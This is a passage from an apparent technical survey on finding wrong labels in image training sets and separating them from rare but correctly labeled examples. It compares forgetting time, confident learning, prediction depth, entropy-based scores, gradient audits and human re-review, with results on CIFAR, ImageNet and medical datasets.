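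Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, found less agreement in a related setting. They took networks trained on ImageNet, trained them further on retinal scans or bird photographs, and estimated how fast each network forgot each training image. These estimates had rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 between two runs with different seeds, and only 0.30 between two network designs on the retinal scans. Less than 1% of images showed steady loss without recovery, and networks commonly forgot an image and then relearned it. Some relearning is inevitable here because the images stayed in the training set, whereas Maini and colleagues stop training on the old half. Even so, a forgetting time from a single run is probably noisy, and averaging over several seeds is worth the extra compute.

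### Replications and successors

Ravikumar and colleagues came closest to an independent replication. With 10% random errors, forgetting time had AUCs of 0.936 on CIFAR-10 and 0.866 on CIFAR-100, almost exactly the original figures. With 1% errors, the AUCs rose to 0.963 and 0.892, perhaps because training on a cleaner second half of the data moves the model further from the wrong labels.

Their own measure, *cumulative sample loss*, did better. It adds up an example's loss over every epoch of one ordinary training run, so it requires no second dataset or extra training.

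| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| forgetting time | 0.936 | 0.866 |
| loss curvature | 0.982 | 0.989 |
| cumulative sample loss | 0.987 | 0.990 |

These are AUCs for 10% random errors. Differences in training may matter as much as the choice of measure. In earlier work by Garg and colleagues, from the same research group, loss curvature reached only 0.843 on CIFAR-100 with the same share of errors. Ravikumar and colleagues also compare their measure with a learning time that counts from the first correct prediction, even if the network later gets the example wrong. This version did no better than chance on CIFAR-10, while the learning time that Maini and colleagues defined reached 0.740.

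Cumulative loss was designed as a substitute for the memorisation score, and the two had a correlation of 0.79 on CIFAR-100. Yet it is good at finding wrong labels, even though the memorisation score confuses them with rare examples. With an AUC of 0.99, only about 2% of the correctly labeled images, or 900 out of 45,000, could be mixed in evenly with the wrong ones. Feldman and Zhang found about 18,000 CIFAR-100 images with memorisation scores above 0.25, so cumulative loss must rank most of these below the planted errors. Those 900 could still include the rarest images, which are most easily mistaken for errors. Ravikumar and colleagues did not test this or try label errors that depend on the image.

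A second dataset is also unnecessary for finding random label errors with simpler networks. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.977 to 0.999 for EL2N, the early error score, after ten epochs of training networks without convolutions. At that point the networks had memorised few of the wrong labels, so their predictions still followed the correctly labeled majority. These correctly labeled examples thus push predictions away from a wrong label from the start of the first training, as they do in the second. The second training could still help distinguish rare examples from mislabeled ones. The network gets rare examples wrong early in the first training too, but once it has fit them, training on unrelated new data should mostly not change its predictions for them.

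Other recent work proposes substitutes for the memorisation score that take less compute. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* adds up how strongly the loss responds to changes in each input over the course of training. Like learning time, this measure tracks memorisation whether the label is right or wrong.

Learning time and forgetting time also carry some of the same information. Hacohen and Tuytelaars, in *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that networks trained on a series of tasks are less prone to forget the examples they learned quickly. But Maini and colleagues found that networks learn complex examples slowly and still remember them. The gain from combining the two times on CIFAR-100 also suggests that neither can replace the other.

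Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, adapted the idea to pictures and captions from the web, which are too numerous to train on until the network fits them all. They took a model that had already learned to match pictures with captions, trained it for five epochs on another collection, and kept the 90% of web pairs with the best average match over those epochs. A new model trained on 64 million unfiltered pairs classified 26.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly without training on ImageNet labels, and filtering raised this to 28.2%. A method that hides any writing in a picture before checking the caption reached 32.5%. In a sample of 500 pairs, 3.7% had captions unrelated to the picture, so wrong captions were a small part of the problem. The adapted score averages how well each pair matches instead of measuring how fast the match declines, so it may penalise pairs that the model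 had never matched well.

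## Alternative labels, augmentation and training history as further tests

Second-split forgetting time measures when a network stops predicting a label, but not which class it predicts instead. That class can also help distinguish mislabeled examples from atypical ones. In the earlier invented example, the two pictures had almost the same memorisation score, but held-out networks consistently predicted "deer" for the ordinary deer labeled "horse", while their predictions for the horse seen from above were scattered.

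### What held-out networks predict instead

Confident learning, the algorithm behind the benchmark audits by Northcutt and colleagues, turns this difference into a test. As Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang describe in *Confident Learning* (2019), it has four steps:

1. Split the dataset into four parts, and predict the class probabilities in each part with a model trained on the other three.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all the examples labeled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
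3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them as the likely true class.
4. Flag the example if this class differs from the given label.

Suppose a picture of a dog has the label "fox", and the thresholds are 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog". If the model gives "fox" a probability of 0.1 and "dog" 0.9, only "dog" reaches its threshold, so the method flags the picture. Each class has its own threshold because networks are more confident about some classes than others.

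If no class reaches its threshold, the method leaves the example out of its count. The horse seen from above is therefore not counted as mislabeled, since no class gets close to 0.8. Reviewers can also rank examples by the probability of the given label minus that of the best alternative. If we treat the shares of networks in the earlier table as probabilities, this difference is −0.90 for the ordinary deer and about −0.15 for the horse seen from above.

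Confident learning would wrongly flag the spotted foal among trees, which is correctly labeled "horse", because held-out networks gave "deer" a share of 0.90. It would also miss the deer seen from above, for which the predictions are scattered, and accept the moose labeled "horse", because the networks have learned to classify moose as horses.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that their method finds all the wrong labels and no others under certain conditions, but those conditions exclude the hard cases. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the model gives every deer the same probabilities, so no deer is unusual. A more general version allows errors in each probability as long as it stays on the correct side of its threshold, but the foal's probability is on the wrong side. Both versions also assume that label errors depend only on the true class, which rules out a dataset where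 annotators mislabel moose more often than other deer.

Models can also agree on a class other than the given label because the classes overlap. ImageNet has two classes for the same maillot, a kind of swimsuit, and confident learning estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labeled "projectile", a broader class. A missile is a projectile, so the label is "wrong" only in the sense that a more specific one exists.

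### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, look for similar evidence inside the network. After each of a series of layers, they find the 30 training images whose features are closest to those of a given image and use their labels to vote on its class. The image's *prediction depth* is the earliest layer from which every vote matches the network's final prediction. Depth in a single network predicted how much 24 other networks agreed on an image, so it can partly replace a large ensemble.

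Researchers trained 250 networks on random 90% subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared each image's average depth in networks that had trained on it with its average depth in networks that had not. The extremes of these two averages give four kinds of example, illustrated here by pictures labeled "bird".

| Depth when held out | Depth when trained on | Kind of example | Pictures of birds |
|---|---|---|---|
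| low | low | easy | small garden birds |
| low | high | looks like a different class | birds in flight against a blue background |
| high | low | ambiguous unless the label is given | ostriches |
| high | high | ambiguous | unclear photographs and rare sub-groups |

Mislabeled pictures of ordinary objects look like a different class, but so do correctly labeled birds that resemble airplanes, which are real counterparts of the foal. Held-out networks agreed with each other much more about pictures that look like a different class than about either ambiguous kind, so strong agreement doesn't show which labels are wrong. A mislabeled picture from a rare group would probably be ambiguous, like a correctly labeled picture from such a group.

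The middle layers may sometimes support a correct label that the final prediction contradicts. For the 100 images that best fitted the description "ambiguous unless the label is given", a vote at the fourth layer was right 98% of the time, compared with 25% for the full network. Baldock and colleagues had selected these images partly because early layers connected them to their given label during training, so the gain could be much smaller for an ordinary list of suspect labels.

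Scattered predictions are uncertain evidence that an example is rare, because disagreement between networks also depends on how they were trained. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, trained groups of eight small networks on a problem where the data did not determine the answer. The true uncertainty from this source stayed at 0.368 nats (a unit of information), but the networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 because they all converged on the same evenly split prediction.

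Counting votes can hide uncertainty. If ten networks each give "deer" 51% and "horse" 49%, all ten vote for "deer", which looks like firm agreement. Confident learning avoids this mistake by using probabilities. The networks used to compute memorisation scores also train on different subsets, which adds variation that comes from the data, so their votes may still differ.

### The shape of a consistency profile

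The consistency profile shows how held-out accuracy changes with the amount of training data. Jiang and colleagues average the profile to compute the C-score, which discards the information in its shape. The table gives invented profiles for a ten-class dataset, where guessing is right 10% of the time. The second row assumes that any one of the four similar pictures is enough to teach the network the label.

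| Picture | Given label | 10% of data | 50% of data | 90% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary horse | horse | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| horse seen from above, with four similar pictures | horse | 0.34 | 0.94 | almost 1 |
| horse seen from above, with none | horse | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| spotted foal among trees | horse | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| ordinary deer | horse (wrong) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
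| moose, where most moose have the label "horse" | horse (wrong) | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| another moose in that dataset | deer | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

A rising profile means that other examples support the label, and a falling one means that a common pattern conflicts with it. Jiang and colleagues marked some of the CIFAR images with the lowest profiles as possibly mislabeled, some as ambiguous and others as atypical. In the table, the profile falls for the mislabeled deer, the foal and the correctly labeled moose, but rises for the mislabeled moose. Conflict with a common pattern is a reason to look at an image, but it doesn't establish whether the label or the pattern is wrong.

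A fall is also hard to measure, because the accuracy starts near chance. With networks trained on 90% of the data, any particular image would have been left out of training for only about 200 of the 2,000 networks that Jiang and colleagues trained. With 100 classes, about two of those 200 would be right by guessing, and there is a 13% chance that none would be. Zero correct predictions would therefore be weak evidence that accuracy had dropped below chance. A rise in predictions of a particular alternative, such as "deer" going from 10% to 93%, would be much easier to detect.

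### Augmentation aimed at uncertain examples

If a network does poorly on rare examples because it has too little data, more data should help it more with those examples than with mislabeled ones. D'souza and colleagues tested this with *data augmentation*, which makes altered copies of training images, in this case random crops and mirror images.

The experiments used two kinds of training set, built from both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 20% noisy, 20% atypical and 60% typical examples. The noisy examples had shuffled labels. In one version, the atypical examples were images that appeared once, while typical images appeared twice. In the other, the atypical examples were the 20% of images with the lowest C-scores.

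D'souza and colleagues then ranked all the examples by the probability that the network gave their labels, under three training schemes:

- Without augmentation, the noisy and atypical examples overlapped heavily, and the ranking could not distinguish them by the end of training.
- With standard augmentation of every image, the atypical examples rose in the ranking and most noisy ones stayed at the bottom, though the noisy ones began to rise late in training.
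- With targeted augmentation, the two groups stayed apart throughout. This scheme altered every image for three epochs, and after that only the 20% with the lowest probabilities in each epoch.

Targeted augmentation also gave the highest test accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 83.1% for its frequency-based version, compared with 67.7% for standard augmentation and 60.7% for no augmentation. On CIFAR-100 it came second, with 48.8% against 54.3% for standard augmentation. The scheme that best separates the two groups therefore does not always give the highest test accuracy.

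Neither version is a good test of rarity. A horse image that appears once instead of twice is not rare if the dataset contains thousands of similar horses. The images with low C-scores are more unusual, but some may have wrong labels. If 5.85% of CIFAR-100's training labels are wrong, as Northcutt and colleagues estimated for its test set, and all of these have low C-scores, they would make up 29% of the supposedly atypical group. For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 3 or 4%. The planted errors in the C-score version were the easiest kind to find because they were among the remaining, more typical images.

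The share of images that the targeted scheme altered also happened to equal the share with noisy labels. Once the network had learned most of the atypical images, the scheme would have altered mainly mislabeled ones, making them harder to memorise. In a dataset with 1% wrong labels, most of the altered images would have correct labels, and nobody has shown that the scheme would separate atypical from mislabeled images as well.

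Crops and mirror images can't supply missing evidence either. Mirroring the horse seen from above doesn't add a new horse, and a mirrored copy of the mislabeled deer seen from above keeps the wrong label. Nothing in the data conflicts with either label, so augmentation should help the network fit both. Altered copies of the foal, however, would still conflict with the deer and could look like noise.

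### Which kind of data would help

D'souza and colleagues base their method on a common distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data is supposed to reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the data and is supposed to be irreducible. D'souza and colleagues treat rare examples as cases of epistemic uncertainty and noisy ones as cases of aleatoric uncertainty.

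Young proves that uncertainty from lack of knowledge is not the same as uncertainty that more training data would reduce. Suppose one hidden coin toss determines the label of every example in region B, while each label in region A has its own toss. All the training data come from region A. Someone who knew the hidden toss could predict the labels in B perfectly, so our uncertainty about them is entirely a lack of knowledge. No amount of data from A would reduce that uncertainty, although a single labeled example from B would remove it.

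Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce. In practice, the boundary is gradual. If a small share η of the training data comes from region B, the uncertainty doesn't fall much until there are on the order of 1/η examples.

Whether more data would help with label checking therefore depends on the kind of data. More pictures from the same collection may include almost no animals seen from above, but a search for overhead photographs of deer could settle the case quickly. Checking the antlered animals labeled "horse" against the annotators' written instructions might settle what more pictures cannot. Error from a wrong label is also reducible in practice, because we can ask someone else to label the picture.

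### Entropy and agreement during training

Held-out predictions require extra models, but a single training run produces a history of predictions for every example. One way to summarise this history is with *entropy*, which is 0 when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when it gives every class the same probability. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that entropy fell steadily during training for correctly labeled medical images and stayed high for mislabeled ones (*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*).

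But some correctly labeled images were just as hard. The entropy of one correctly labeled nevus (a mole) followed almost the same curve as that of another nevus mislabeled "melanoma". The researchers therefore gave entropy a sign, positive in epochs when the network's prediction matches the given label and negative when it doesn't, and summed it over all epochs to get the *signed entropy integral*. A hard but correctly labeled image may start with negative values that later positive ones offset, while a mislabeled image tends to stay negative.

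To choose a cut-off, they assigned some randomly chosen images to an invented extra class, so those labels were certain to be wrong. They then flagged every image that scored below this group's average.

The table shows results on skin photographs, retinal scans and prostate tissue when 10% of the labels were wrong and the errors followed a classifier's confusions. The F1 score combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that the method flags. Flagging every label would score 18%.

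| Method | Skin | Retina | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| signed entropy integral | 47.8% | 46.6% | 73.2% |
| the same without the sign | 35.3% | 42.9% | 51.8% |
| signed entropy in the last epoch only | 35.7% | 39.2% | 41.7% |
| area under the margin | 43.0% | 41.4% | 61.3% |
| confident learning | 38.1% | 34.1% | 51.9% |

The area under the margin is the average, over training, of how far the network favours the given label over the best alternative. Both the sign and the full history helped. Scores were higher when more labels were wrong. For skin, the score was 79.9% when half the labels were wrong, but flagging every example would then score 67%.

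The signed entropy integral also did best on real label errors. For chest X-rays in the CheXpert dataset, Li, Zheng and colleagues compared labels extracted from radiology reports with the majority vote of five radiologists. The method had an F1 score of 83.6%, against 80.3% for the area under the margin and 68.9% for confident learning. On CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 relabeled by people, its F1 score was 81.4%, against 67.6% for confident learning.

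The formula could hurt rare examples because a confident disagreement with the label has low entropy and barely lowers the score, while an unsure disagreement lowers it a lot. If a network in training gave the predictions in the earlier table, each epoch would subtract about 0.36 for the ordinary deer labeled "horse" and 2.16 for the correctly labeled horse seen from above. The method works only if networks learn the rare picture soon enough to offset the larger subtractions. The researchers did not select their hard examples for rarity, and they leave ambiguous images and disagreement between annotators to future work, although both are common in medicine.

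### Early predictions of the correct label

Networks usually predict the correct class of a mislabeled example before they fit its given label. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* measured how often this happened on MNIST with random label errors, using a network without convolutions. After five epochs, the network predicted the correct digit for 96% of the mislabeled images when 20% of labels were wrong, and for 83% when 80% were wrong. It predicted the wrong given label for at most 3%. Memorisation began at around epoch 10 to 12 and was half complete by about epoch 18 to 23.

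These early predictions can expose errors and suggest corrections. Comparing them with the given labels is essential for finding the errors. Over the first ten epochs, entropy alone had an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.69 for this task, while the loss on the given label reached 0.98 to almost 1. With 80% wrong labels, averaging the loss over 50 epochs instead of ten lowered its AUC from 0.98 to 0.72, because the network had begun to fit the errors.

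Systematic errors shorten or remove this early phase. In another experiment, 40% of the images of each digit were labeled as the next digit, so many 3s had the label "4". After one epoch, the network already predicted the wrong label for 21% of the mislabeled images. The figure would have been 19% if its predictions had been unrelated to which images were mislabeled, so the network had mostly learned to call some 3s "4" whether or not those images were mislabeled. The moose are an extreme case, where the network predicts the wrong label from the start.

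Rare examples with correct labels pose the opposite problem. An early network will probably mistake the foal for a deer, just as it correctly recognises the mislabeled deer as a deer. MNIST has few unusual digits, so these experiments provide little evidence of how often the network makes this mistake.

### Checking a model that has already fitted the errors

Someone who takes over a trained model may have no record of its early predictions. The trained model returns almost every given label, right or wrong, with low loss. But its earlier layers can still contain evidence that a label is wrong. When Baldock and colleagues randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, votes based on a trained network's earlier layers still tended to return a mislabeled image's original class, and the later layers replaced it with the given label.

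Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, use gradients to recover such evidence. An example's gradient lists how each parameter would have to change to fit its label better. Their *label-swap audit* works as follows:

1. Compute each training example's gradient for parameters in the last four blocks of the network, ignore the signs, and divide by the total so that the values add up to 1.
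2. Average these patterns over all the examples with the same given label.
3. Find the other class whose average pattern is most similar to the example's own.
4. Compute the example's gradient again as if it had that class as its label, and flag it if the new pattern fits its class better than the old one did.

The division in step 1 lets the audit work after memorisation. The gradient equals a pattern multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the given label. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.999, this factor shrinks 500-fold, so the loss and the size of the gradient become uninformative. Dividing by the total cancels the factor and leaves the pattern.

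On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, of which about 40% are wrong, the audit had an AUC of 0.965 after the network had fitted 99% of the wrong labels. The AUC was 0.757 for the loss and 0.747 for an estimate of self-influence from the final model's gradients. Across 22 image tests, removing the flagged examples and retraining raised test accuracy by 11.5 points on average, while removing the same number of random examples changed it by less than two points either way. The audit was weaker on text, with an average AUC of 0.723.

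Confident learning ranked the errors about as well as the audit in 11 of the image tests, with an average AUC of 0.969 against the audit's 0.958. Its four extra training runs took about 23 minutes, while the audit took 14 seconds. However, the audit covered only 5,000 images, and the extra runs produced predictions for all 50,000. The audit's running time grows in proportion to the number of images, so the difference for the same number of images is closer to tenfold than a hundredfold.

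The audit's flags were correct more often (94% against 85%), but it missed more errors. On the original CIFAR-100 labels, which Li, Fan and colleagues treat as clean, the audit flagged 1.0% of images and confident learning flagged 4.6%. They count the lower rate in the audit's favour, but if several percent of the original labels are wrong, some of confident learning's extra flags could be correct.

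That 1.0% is still useful evidence about rare examples, because it amounts to about 500 of 50,000 images, while Feldman and Zhang found about 18,000 with memorisation scores above 0.25. The 1.0% must therefore exclude most memorised images. This may be partly because the audit's networks had already trained on ImageNet, so fewer images were unlike those they had trained on.

Most of the errors the audit misses are between easily confused classes. On CIFAR-100N, it found 54% of the errors between broad groups of classes but only 28% of those within a group. In a test with 1,000 species of plants and animals, it found 97% of the errors when the wrong species was chosen at random, but only 49% when it was a close relative. The audit also computes the average patterns from the given labels, so if most moose are labeled "horse", their pattern becomes part of the average for horses.

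| Test | What it needs | Evidence on human or other real label errors |
|---|---|---|
| confident learning | four extra training runs | F1 of 68.9% on CheXpert and 67.6% on CIFAR-100N |
| prediction depth | features from every layer; 250 networks in the original study | mislabeled and confusing images picked out by eye |
| consistency profile | 18,000 networks for each CIFAR dataset | accuracy on SVHN rises when the lowest-ranked images are removed |
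| targeted augmentation | one modified training run | none, only shuffled labels |
| signed entropy integral | predictions from every epoch of one run | F1 of 83.6% on CheXpert and 81.4% on CIFAR-100N |
| loss after two epochs | one early copy of the model | AUC of 0.980 on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels |
| label-swap audit | the final model and its labeled training data | AUC of 0.965 on the same labels |

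The early loss is a strong choice for anyone who can still train the model, because it takes almost no extra work and did slightly better than the audit of the final model on these human errors. However, none of the tests has been tried on a dataset with rare examples and wrong labels separately marked by hand.

### Asking people again

A person who recognises the animal can settle the cases where every automatic test fails, such as the foal that is a horse and the animal photographed from above that is a deer. But one person's label is not automatically better than the original. CIFAR-10H collects many people's labels for the same CIFAR-10 images. When Li, Fan and colleagues picked one annotator at random for each image, they found that 5.1% of the labels were wrong. Less than 1% of the original labels in CIFAR-10's test set are wrong, so replacing each of them with one annotator's answer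 would add errors.

If their errors were independent, three reviewers who are each wrong 5.1% of the time would produce a wrong majority for only about 0.8% of images. But real errors cluster on difficult images, which tests tend to flag, so extra reviewers help less there. Hiding both the given label and the model's suggestion may also be safer, because a reviewer who is told that the foal is probably a deer may agree.

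Checking some labels takes more than looking at the image again. Li, Zheng and colleagues note that experienced dermatologists may disagree about a skin lesion until someone examines the tissue. Correcting the desert snake's label likewise depended on tracing the photograph to its source, and the experts who checked ImageNet's wild animals knew species that most annotators would not.

Reviewers who check only flagged examples will also miss every error that the test doesn't flag, including most of the moose. They can estimate how common these errors are by checking a random sample of the unflagged examples. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the error rate among the unflagged examples is probably below 1%. If the sample contains errors that resemble each other, reviewers need to write down what the class includes before relabeling, because they can't relabel the moose until someone decides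 whether a moose counts as a horse.
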